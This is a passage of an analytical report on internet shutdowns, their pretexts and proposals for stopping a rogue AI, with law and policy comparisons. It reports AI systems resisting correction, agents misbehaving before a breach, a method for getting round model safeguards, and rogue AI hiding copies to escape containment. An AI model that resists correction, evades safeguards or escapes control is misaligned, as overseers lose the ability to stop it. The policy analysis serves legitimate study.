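Fixed internet failed in four regions of the Far East that weekend because unknown people had damaged the lines, according to Moskva 24's *Неизвестные повредили линии связи во время выборов на Дальнем Востоке* (2026), so not every lost connection was a shutdown.

There is also an argument against a purely political motive. Mobile internet cuts annoy voters whom the Kremlin wants to keep content, so a government that cared only about the election would have had some reason to avoid them. In a March 2026 poll by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster widely regarded as independent, 77 per cent of respondents said they had recently had trouble with mobile internet. The share who thought the country was on the right track fell from 67 per cent in December 2025 to 55 per cent in April, though Russian Election Monitor says that rising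 prices, taxes and war fatigue also contributed.

But the Kremlin may have had a longer-term aim. Dmitry Gudkov, a former member of parliament, says the authorities are "acclimating society to life without the internet" so that they can cut mobile networks during protests, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone attacks are causing blackouts and shutdowns for Russian mobile internet*. An official in Dagestan, speaking anonymously to The Insider, thought drones were a convenient excuse for moving people from Telegram to a state-backed messenger. Both explanations are speculative. Officials' actions after the election are firmer evidence, because blocking VPNs, which people use to get around censorship, does nothing obvious against drones. At least ten VPN services faced a new wave of blocking that peaked on 25 September, according to The Moscow Times' *После выборов в Думу в России началась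 волна блокировок VPN* (2026).

Drones were probably the real reason for many of Russia's mobile internet cuts, especially short ones during attacks. But they are a poor explanation for the months-long outages and the blocking of foreign websites. The drone threat can therefore be a real reason in one region and a pretext in another, even on the same day.

### Iran's cyber-defence shutdown

Iran's internet shutdown of June 2025 is the closest precedent for a shutdown that officials would blame on AI. The government said it was cutting off access because of hostile activity inside computer networks, which ordinary people could not see.

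Defence against cyberattack was one of the official reasons for Iran's internet restrictions, but not the first. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The same day, Iranian telecoms officials announced temporary restrictions to prevent misuse by the Israeli military and to stop disinformation, according to Combs (2025). Traffic soon dropped by almost half. Later that week Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel hacking group, claimed a cyberattack. On 17 June the government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, confirmed that the restrictions were deliberate and called them "temporary, targeted, and controlled", according to The Record's *Iran curbs internet access to ward off Israel’s cyberattacks*. The next day Iran was almost entirely offline.

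Mohajerani also mentioned the hacking of a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Security Affairs. ThaiCERT's *Iran Shuts Down Nationwide Internet Access to Counter Cyberattacks from Israel* (2025) reports that she said the enemy was controlling drones through the network. By 20 June she was describing the restrictions as a response to cyberattacks amid "psychological warfare", according to Iran International's *Iran justifies Internet restrictions amid 'psychological and cyber' threats* (2025). Several of these reasons could be true at once, but officials cited stopping disinformation, which means controlling what people read, before they said anything about protecting banks.

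The shutdown's technical design gives the cyber-defence claim some support. Filterwatch's *Iran’s Internet Status in the First Week of Israel’s Attack* (2025) reports that the authorities blocked incoming connections as well as outgoing ones. Blocking incoming connections hinders hackers abroad, but a government that wanted only to stop people reading foreign news or sending out videos would have had much less need to do it. The Internet Society found a matching pattern, with many Iranian networks still visible in the world's routing data while their services were unreachable from outside.

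The shutdown's timing and duration also fit a wartime emergency fairly well. It began with the war and, according to the Internet Society, lasted 11 days and 22 hours, with full restoration on 25 June, just after the ceasefire. But hackers could have continued after the ceasefire, so if cyberattacks had been the only concern, officials would have had reason to wait for signs that the attacks had stopped. The quick restoration suggests that they were responding to the war as a whole, including leaks, spies and rumours.

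The shutdown's scope is the part that its stated reason, cyberattacks, explains least well. The known targets included a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange, which the government could have isolated. Instead, it disconnected a country of 92 million people and imposed a telephone blackout, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025). A telephone blackout does little to protect a bank's servers. The monitoring group NetBlocks pointed out that civilians had lost access to safety alerts during a war. On 18 June, the authorities began allowlisting selected websites and platforms.

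Iran's published evidence proved that there was a threat, but not that the shutdown was necessary. The attacks were real, and their perpetrators boasted about them. But Mohajerani's statements did not explain why protecting a bank required cutting off everyone's messages.

Iran's later shutdowns make the government's explanation for the June 2025 shutdown look less credible, although they cannot settle what officials were thinking at the time. The country had another two-hour outage on 5 July 2025, after the fighting had ended, and the government cut the internet again during the protests of January 2026. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked, connectivity fell to about 4 per cent of its usual level. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) likens that disconnection to the one in June 2025. A government can use the same system to keep hackers out during a war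 and to keep protesters quiet in peacetime, and it may give a different reason each time.

### Whether shutdowns do what officials say

Evidence about effectiveness matters because a government that keeps using a failed measure may have another motive. It may also be stubborn, or afraid of being blamed if it stops and an attack follows.

The only evidence on whether shutdowns reduce drone strikes is a crude before-and-after comparison. The Insider cites a Ukrainian open-source project that counted 23 successful drone strikes on Russia in March 2025, 11 in April and 21 in May. Military reports gave at least 15 more for the first 18 days of June, a rate of about 25 a month. Strikes did not fall even though shutdowns increased from 39 in May to 161 in those 18 days.

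These figures don't prove that the cuts were useless. Ukraine may have launched more drones in June, and more might have got through without the cuts. The counts also come from different sources, none of them neutral. A better study would compare similar attacks with mobile internet on and off, and measure what share of the drones hit their targets. The cuts also put people in danger by keeping some from escaping drone attacks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

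Thailand's cuts against scam centres in Myanmar hurt local residents but failed to keep the centres offline, since the centres had money and a strong reason to stay connected. Rosson and Anthonio report that the centres switched to Starlink and their own generators, and even sold power to residents at a large markup.

Research on protests suggests the same. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a study of protests in India by the political scientist Jan Rydzak, found that shutdowns were associated with more violent protest, while their effect on peaceful demonstrations was unclear. He argues that peaceful protest depends more on communication, so people who cannot coordinate may turn to tactics that need less planning. Studies of this kind are hard to interpret because officials tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble, so some of the violence might have happened anyway. Still,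 the finding does not support the common claim that shutdowns calm crowds.

Internet shutdowns during exams have a narrower aim, and they may well make it harder to share answers by phone. But Iraq has repeated them every year since 2016, so they have not made the exams secure enough to be held without them.

### Why an AI threat would be harder to check

Outsiders could test Russia's explanation because drone attacks are public events. Residents hear the explosions, governors announce how many drones they have shot down, and satellites photograph the fires. The Insider needed a list of attacks to compare with the shutdowns. Anyone can check an exam shutdown against the public exam timetable. Even in Iran, hackers publicly claimed responsibility. A rogue AI might leave only computer logs, and the company or ministry that held them could refuse to publish them, saying they would help someone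 repeat the attack.

Outsiders would learn less from timing, because an AI system can misbehave for weeks before anybody announces it, as OpenAI's agents did before the July breach. A government that learned of a similar problem could wait until the week of a protest to declare an emergency, and the threat would still be genuine.

Geographic fit would be even less useful. A drone has a limited range, but software can run on any suitable computer with a connection, so officials could claim that almost any city was at risk. It would also be hard to tell when the danger had passed. Investigators would have to show that no working copy of the AI remained anywhere, which may be impossible if it had escaped onto machines nobody had identified. A minister who wanted to prolong a shutdown could say that the search was continuing.

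The best remaining test would probably be to check who stays connected. An AI needs chips and electricity wherever it runs, so officials who believed one was loose in the country's data centres would have good reason to isolate those buildings first. Outsiders can often tell from network measurements whether a data centre is still online. If the data centres stayed connected to the outside world while phones in the capital lost service, officials would struggle to explain how the shutdown contained the AI.

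## What do plans to stop a rogue AI ask to switch off?

Most published plans for stopping a rogue AI would act on the AI service or the computers that run it, not on public networks. A few would go further and cut the networks or the electricity. The plans also differ on who should give the order. Some leave the decision to the AI company, some give it to a minister, and the most ambitious might give it to the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

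### Orders to the AI company

After the July breach, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running.

The bill would require developers above a set level of computing power and revenue to keep the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), end access to a model, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures if an incident met the bill's definition.

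A developer that received such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system was doing. Perez found no other proposal with this requirement. If the government let investigators see the record, they could compare it with the Secretary's reasons for the order, which would help them detect a pretext.

The Secretary could use these powers to take a chatbot away from millions of people. But the bill does not cover servers, chips or electricity, and none of its four measures would let the Secretary turn off anyone's mobile data. By early October 2026 it had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

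An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. It would have required AI companies to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Each company would have had to set out in advance when it would do this and consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that hardly any other bill mentions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's newer plan for emergency shut-off orders would let the state step in if a company failed to act.

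Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, also rely mainly on developers. They ask AI companies to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They want governments to keep track of computing resources and to consider making companies report incidents. They do not recommend cutting public networks. They note that companies' safety frameworks have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Any law in this area will face the same problem, because the reach of an emergency power depends on what officials may call an emergency.

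Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was an export-control measure prompted by worry about what people might do with the models, neither of which had gone rogue.

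According to Perez, officials pointed to a known method of getting round the models' safeguards, but they published neither the order nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the method. The disruption to the public was small, since people lost two products for less than three weeks and could use others. But an order about foreigners also cut off Americans, and outsiders had very little information to check the reason for it.

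### Which stopping powers are already law?

The Commerce Department used export controls partly because the United States has no federal law on stopping an AI system. Such laws are rare elsewhere too. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in only seven. He counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that it can be halted.

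| Instrument | What someone can stop | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems in use; the availability of systems and general-purpose models | The company using the system; regulators can act on availability | A safety risk or a breach of the rules |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A running system or service | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
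| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A breach of safety duties, which may mean the service | The science minister | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A running system | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | The output of illegal content, or the service | The provider; regulators | Illegal content, or a provider that refuses to correct it |
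| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The service | The provider; regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee's use of a system | The provider; public lawyers can sue | The licensee disables the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running AI system. The EU act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. National regulators can order a company to withdraw a system from the market, and the European Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model. A company that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

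Korea's older act spreads its power most widely, letting the head of any central agency require an emergency shutdown. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law sets up no institution to manage it. With so many officials holding the power, one of them could also use it as a pretext. But the act's trigger, "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", is much narrower than national security or public order, the reasons governments usually give for shutdowns.

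The Chinese rules come closest to censorship. A generative AI provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Perez describes the rules as built for information control. A government with powers like these can cut off a source of information without mentioning rogue AI, while leaving everyone's internet connection up.

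Powers over an AI "service" could also reach further than their drafters intended. Many companies now build AI assistants into messaging apps and search engines. If a law does not distinguish the assistant from the app that contains it, an order to suspend the service might also cut off messaging, which would count as an internet shutdown.

Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but none commits the company to building a way to stop a model already in use.

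### Is the missing piece legal authority?

Perez thinks governments need more authority to stop harmful AI, and supports this with a study of 1,213 past incidents from a public database. He used two language models to classify them and settled many of the harder disagreements himself. Nobody stopped the AI in 972 of the incidents, about 80 per cent. In 632 of those a stop would have been possible, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and the other 126 lacked the technology.

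Those totals are a weak argument for emergency powers over rogue AI, because most of the incidents involve other problems, such as deepfakes and biased software. The classification also tends to count problems as legal gaps. For example, Perez treats harmful AI content spread through platforms as a legal problem, even though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen it out beforehand.

For agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the result is reversed. The missing element was technology in 30 cases and authority in only five. Even this small group provides little evidence about rogue AI, since 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

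Only two of the 1,213 incidents in the database involve a system resisting being stopped. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unprompted political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The database therefore contains almost no examples of the emergency that the new powers are for, though it covers only reported incidents, and most of the systems in it are far less capable than those of 2026. Anyone who writes such a power now has to guess what the emergency will look like, which makes it tempting to write the power broadly.

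### Data centres, chips and power

An order to the AI company may not stop an agent completely. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received after the model stops answering, and it may try another tool if it loses one. Halting the agent at any of the six places cannot recall a message it has already sent.

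None of the laws Perez surveys covers servers, processors or electricity, so he proposes an emergency authority to order a halt at what he calls the infrastructure layer. He also wants to require whoever controls each of the six places to keep a means of stopping the agent there. His list is not meant to be complete, but it does not include the telephone and internet networks that the public uses.

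The rejected British proposal to let officials power down a data centre also belongs at this layer. Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have a much larger goal. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that believes advanced AI will probably lead to human extinction unless governments stop its development. The first paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use around the world, possibly for decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

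Barnett and Scher's plan is mostly about long-term control, although the switch's name suggests a button for emergencies. They want governments to build the means for a halt before they agree that one is necessary. The switch could have several levels, so that a government could stop one kind of activity and leave others running. A first version might cover only the United States.

Their paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions. It leaves open who should control the switch, how many false alarms would be acceptable and how to stop someone from using the switch to seize power illegitimately. They do argue that an internationally coordinated switch carries less risk of authoritarian control than the other ways of reaching a global halt.

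*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes how governments might halt AI development by controlling the specialised chips it needs in large numbers. Governments would track chip shipments from the manufacturers, gather the chips into registered data centres and inspect those buildings. They could then limit what each data centre does or shut it down. Rival states could also agree to stop making new chips, and each could check from outside that the others were complying, because chip factories are few, large and expensive.

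Much of this is possible with existing tools. The paper rates shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as technically ready, but chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use are still at an early stage.

Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers from a halt, but they say governments may have to restrict or monitor them if dangerous models can run on ordinary hardware. Their list of possible measures also includes monitoring AI researchers' computers and tracking the researchers' locations. Such measures could be seriously repressive without disconnecting anybody. They acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting would require even more intrusive controls later.

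In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say the first job would be to find the hardware running the rogue AI, perhaps by tracing its internet address. If the AI had stayed inside data centres, shutting them down would be fairly simple. They are unsure whether anyone could stop it if it had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research on last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and using widespread cyberweapons.

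A power cut would take down public networks as well, because routers and phone masts need electricity. It might also affect households before it affected the AI, because large data centres normally have backup generators and most homes do not. Like the scam centres in Myanmar, a rogue AI in a well-equipped data centre could keep running after the surrounding town lost power, at least until the fuel ran out. If officials knew which building the AI was in, they would do better to cut power only there.

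An electromagnetic pulse looks like an even worse option. Vermeer (2025) estimates in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that it would take 50 to 100 high-altitude nuclear explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with strong pulses. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would disable, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

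### Why a global internet shutdown would probably fail

Vermeer, who works at RAND, asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop a rogue AI. He considers only a catastrophe in which an AI is copying itself around the world and threatens large numbers of people or the survival of the US government. He looks at measures Washington might take alone and quickly. He leaves out local measures, such as splitting off particular networks or cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be important in any overall response.

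One approach would be to disrupt the system that tells networks where to send each other's traffic. This would require controlling nearly all the largest backbone companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Even then, a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

Another approach would target the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The United States has more reach over the servers at the top of this system, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based there. But other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups might keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and skip the lookup. People depend on names much more than software does, so this kind of shutdown could disconnect the public without stopping the AI.

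Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for an AI to evade, but also much harder to carry out. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks cutting the busiest connections could seriously slow an AI's spread, but he sees no practical way to cut them all in time.

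Even if a global shutdown worked, it would contain the AI without destroying it. People would then have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services struggled with the outage. Vermeer concludes that the available tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning for one together.

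Vermeer's doubts are about disconnecting the whole world. Disconnecting one country is much easier, as Egypt and Iran have shown, and Vermeer notes that coercing the American backbone companies might isolate the United States. But a shutdown that one government can easily order would do much less to contain a global rogue AI than a worldwide one, which would need the cooperation of many countries, so a minister could not fairly cite Vermeer's paper in support of a national blackout.

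A partial network shutdown could still help in a real catastrophe. If copies of an AI were spreading by the hour, slowing them might give engineers time to secure power stations or water systems. This is the best argument for including networks in an emergency plan, and one recent framework does include them.

### A plan that includes public networks

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what governments might do after an AI has escaped control. Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, peer reviewed Vermeer's paper and agrees that a complete global shutdown would be very difficult. But he argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI, even if the AI kept spreading.

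Gruetzemacher's framework has three classes of response. Class 0 covers measures that affect at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, which can mean shutting down groups of computers, disabling robots, or "selective or broad network disruption". Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of systems such as electricity and industrial production. He expects a Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies, so he reserves it for a threat to humanity's control of its own future.

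He also distinguishes an AI that is deliberately fighting human control from an accident, such as many automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a higher level of authority. For accidents, governments would install circuit breakers beforehand that trip automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

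The framework lists national network segmentation among its Class 1 circuit breakers but does not specify which networks would be separated from which. Cutting the links between data centres and power stations might affect the public very little, but cutting the country off from the rest of the world, or one city from another, would be an internet shutdown.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could build circuit breakers now while losing fairly little political support, because similar devices already protect markets, power grids and nuclear reactors. The comparison is reasonable for a switch inside a data centre but less convincing for one that divides a country's networks. A government could also use a network switch against protesters, which it could not do with a stock exchange's circuit breaker.

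He also wants a circuit breaker to default to disconnection if someone compromises it. This makes sense for an AI system, which should stop when its controls fail. But if the same rule applied to a national network, a technical fault or a hacker could take the public offline.

The framework also gives officials reasons to prolong a shutdown. A hostile AI might hide inactive copies and restart when restrictions ended, so Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. He notes that the surest method would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring electricity but keeping networks and consumer devices disconnected. He does not expect governments to do this unless the damage came close to threatening human survival.

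The framework largely leaves out how officials would detect a rogue AI and confirm that they had found one. Gruetzemacher says both are crucial, and he requires very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown. Yet he also wants the response to work when detection and verification are working poorly, because an AI might move faster than people can decide. That concern is fair in a catastrophe, but a false claim would be hardest to challenge when those checks are weak. The framework also doesn't explicitly require the same confidence for network cuts, which are in Class 1.

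Finally, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing society to withstand a shutdown, with secure food supplies, medicines and backup power. He expects leaders to be more willing to order containment if they know the harm will be manageable. Those preparations would save lives in a real emergency, but they would also make an unjustified shutdown easier for a government to impose, as Iran's domestic network already does.

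### How many proposals reach networks the public uses?

The table compares ten proposals, ranging from bills to academic papers, which together cover all three layers. The list is not complete.

| Proposal | What it would switch off | Who decides | Where | Does it cut public networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | AI systems | Mainly developers | Any country | No |
| S.B. 1047 | AI models and their training | The developer | California | No |
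| California's newer plan | AI models | The state, if the company fails to act | California | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI models, or access to them | Secretary of Homeland Security | United States | No |
| British proposal | Data centres | The government | United Kingdom | No |
| Perez | The infrastructure that AI runs on | A public authority | Any country | No |
| Barnett and Scher | Dangerous AI development and use | The US, the UN Security Council or a coalition | Worldwide | No |
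| Barnett and colleagues | Chips and data centres; perhaps parts of the power grid | Governments acting together | Worldwide | Only through power cuts |
| Gruetzemacher | Data centres, networks and power | Officials, at higher levels as severity rises | National and international | Yes |
| Vermeer | The global internet | The US government | Worldwide | Yes, but he doubts it would work |

Two of the ten plans would directly cut networks that the public uses, and a third might do so by cutting the power. Vermeer examines a shutdown without recommending it, so only Gruetzemacher's framework makes network cuts a regular part of its plan. None of the bills in the table does. The two plans that reach furthest beyond AI companies and data centres, Gruetzemacher's and the MIRI appendix, are researchers' proposals with no legal force.

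Perez's survey found no binding requirement to stop an AI in the three international agreements he examined: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD's AI principles. The OECD principles recommend mechanisms for overriding AI systems or taking them out of service, but they are not legally binding. The EU act binds its member states, and the powers it gives public authorities concern whether companies may offer an AI system or model. None of the seven binding instruments, as Perez describes them, authorises anyone to cut a public network. However, his survey covers only instruments written for AI, and governments that shut down the internet today generally rely on older laws about telecommunications, security and public order.

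## What does international law already say about cutting communications?

Two bodies of international law apply when a government cuts communications, and most governments have accepted both. Telecommunications law allows cutoffs on almost any grounds, while human rights law allows them only under strict conditions.

### The telecommunications treaty

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates the world's phone, radio and data networks, and all UN member states belong to it. Article 33 of the ITU constitution recognises the public's right to correspond by the international telecommunication service. Articles 34 and 35 let governments interrupt it.

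The first part of Article 34 lets a state stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must immediately tell the office that sent the telegram, unless doing so would endanger security. The second part lets a state cut off any other private telecommunications, which today means nearly everything, on the same grounds. This part does not require the state to notify anyone, only to follow its own national law.

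Article 34 suits a targeted stop better than a blackout, because it covers communications that appear dangerous, and most people's messages do not. Article 35 is much broader, letting a state suspend the international service altogether, or only with certain countries or for certain kinds of traffic. The state does not have to give a reason, but it must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General.

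Article 35 also covers traffic in transit, so Sudan could use it to cut the connection that Chad depends on. Other law might still protect Chad. CCDCOE's *Scenario 24*, an analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, examines a cut with cross-border effects under the law on sovereignty, human rights and transboundary harm (damage that one state causes in another).

Under Articles 34 and 35, a state needs no outside approval to cut communications. The articles set no time limit and do not require the state to try a narrower measure first. If a member breaks the rules, the others have undertaken only to inform and, as appropriate, assist one another. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility towards users, particularly for damages. Article 40 gives absolute priority to communications about safety of life, but this has no effect on a service that is switched off.

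Iran has used these provisions to justify its shutdowns, according to *Internet shutdowns*, an article by the international law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm could not establish whether Iran had notified other states of the 2026 shutdown. Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, says Iran failed to give this notice for earlier shutdowns.

Iran's ambassador in Geneva told the ITU Council that Articles 34, 35 and 45 of the ITU Constitution recognise both the public's right to telecommunications and states' sovereign right to regulate them (Bahreini, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali BAHREINI before ITU Council 202*). But the public's right is in Article 33, and Article 45 is about radio interference. The ambassador was asking for help to rebuild networks damaged in the war, and he did not mention Iran's own shutdown.

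The ITU's decisions can also help a government keep people offline. In November 2025 its Radio Regulations Board asked Iran to keep finding and deactivating Starlink terminals that Iran had not authorised, and urged Norway to make sure Starlink's operator disabled them. The Board's job is to apply radio rules, and as Hogan Lovells points out, it did not discuss why Iranians were using the terminals.

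*Ending Internet shutdowns* (Voule 2021), a report by a UN special rapporteur, called on the ITU to issue guidance that Articles 34 and 35 never authorise internet shutdowns. *Internet shutdowns* (OHCHR 2022), a report by the UN human rights office, suggests that ITU members consider revising the articles. It also argues that states must already apply them subject to human rights law, which seems right because a permission in one treaty does not release a state from its obligations under another.

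ITU members had a chance to change its constitution at their conference in Doha in November 2026. The ITU's *Documents* page gives 9 March as the deadline for proposing amendments, four months before the Hugging Face breach, so an amendment prompted by it would have come too late. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists agreements on the secure use of AI and the resilience of networks, but mentions no change to either article of the constitution.

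### The human rights test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the main human rights treaty on this subject. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders, and its third paragraph sets the conditions for restricting that freedom. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Myanmar, the country with the most recorded shutdowns, has done neither, so the treaty does not bind either country.

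Access Now's *Kazakhastan Shutdowns Brief* (2026) calls these conditions the three-part test:

- **Legality.** The restriction must have a basis in a clear, public law.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must be necessary for that aim, do no more harm than the aim justifies and be the least intrusive option available.

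The government has to prove that it has met all three conditions. It also may not discriminate.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained the test in General Comment 34 (2011). It considers generic bans on particular sites and systems incompatible with Article 19(3), and it expects governments to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression they restrict and the threat. This requirement is hard to apply to a rogue AI, because the danger would come from software using the network, and a shutdown would silence millions of people whose messages had nothing to do with that danger.

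General comments and UN Human Rights Council resolutions carry weight with courts but do not bind states. The Council's Resolution 32/13, passed in 2016, was the first to address shutdowns, according to ITPro's *UN passes resolution condemning internet shutdowns*. It condemns intentional disruption of access to information online "in violation of international human rights law". That phrase leaves room for lawful shutdowns, and *Public International Law and Internet Shutdowns* (Groningen Journal of International Law, 2020) interprets the resolution as allowing those that meet the strict conditions.

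The UN Human Rights Council has returned to the subject several times. In 2021 it asked OHCHR for the study that became the 2022 report, and in October 2024 it adopted *Promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2024) without a vote. The draft of its *Resolution on human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025) strongly condemned "the use of Internet shutdowns", and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 reports that the Council adopted the resolution by consensus in April 2025. That consensus is weak evidence of governments' commitment, because they give up little by letting a non-binding text through.

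Experts disagree about whether any shutdown can pass the test. Voule's office says nothing can justify one. OHCHR says the same of blanket shutdowns, but accepts that blocking a particular service might be lawful as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances. The covenant itself contains no absolute ban, so the claim that a blanket shutdown can never be lawful is a prediction that it will always fail the test, based on experience with protests, elections and wars. Nobody has yet had to apply the test to a shutdown meant to stop software from copying itself across a country's networks.

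### An election shutdown, step by step

Suppose a government turns off mobile data nationwide from the eve of an election until it announces the results five days later. It says false reports about the count could start riots.

A government first needs a law that sets out when and how officials may cut networks. By OHCHR's reading, a statute that merely lets a minister act "in the interests of public order" is probably too vague. Phoning operators privately to order a shutdown would be worse. Media Defence's *Internet Shutdowns* reports that a UN rapporteur objected in 2017 to shutdowns that officials order covertly or without an obvious legal basis.

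Preventing riots is a legitimate aim because it protects public order, but stopping the opposition from comparing its own vote count with the official one is not. If a shutdown order's real aim is to stop that comparison, it should fail the legitimate-aim test. However, a court will rarely have proof of that aim and may well accept the official reason.

To show necessity, the government would have to prove that there was a serious risk of riots and that cutting mobile data would help prevent them. Rydzak's research in India, which linked shutdowns to more violent protest, would make the second point hard to prove. The government would also have to explain why it could not instead quickly publish the count from each polling station, or act against the specific accounts calling for violence.

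Even a shutdown that prevented some riots might do too much harm to be proportionate. This one almost certainly would, because it would affect every mobile user, including people in towns where nobody expected trouble. Voters could not look up candidates, observers could not send in their counts, and people under attack could not use an app to call for help.

A shutdown fails the test if a smaller measure would have worked, even if the minister who ordered it honestly feared riots. A judge can decide this without knowing what the minister was thinking, so the test protects against pretexts better than a rule that required proof of bad faith.

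### When a government declares an emergency

Article 4 of the covenant lets a state suspend some of its obligations (known as derogation) during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency. It may do only what the situation strictly requires, and its measures may not discriminate or break its other international obligations. It must also immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

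During a proclaimed emergency, a state can suspend freedom of expression, though never the right to life or the ban on torture. But a shutdown must still be strictly necessary, so the government still has to look for a narrower measure.

*Management of Cyberspace and Communication Restrictions* (2026), from Iran's High Council for Human Rights, relies on Article 4 to defend the January blackout. It describes a "hybrid" threat of street violence, false news and cyberattacks on banks and public services. It says emergency measures must be necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary, but does not mention the official proclamation and notice to other states that Article 4 also requires. It also says the country is in a "quasi-emergency", a category not found in the covenant.

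Iran's account of the facts is also weak. Iran claims that the restrictions mostly affected certain foreign platforms, but Hogan Lovells reports that connectivity to the global internet fell by about 98 per cent. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, concluded in its *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that Iran had acted contrary to its duties on expression, assembly and association.

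With very few changes, the High Council's argument could be used to blame AI agents instead of foreign hackers. It quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that some restrictions might remain until all threats were "fully neutralized".

### What the courts have decided

Courts have issued fairly few rulings on shutdowns. Barata (2024) explains in *Internet Shutdowns in International Law* that very few of the cases people bring focus on human rights.

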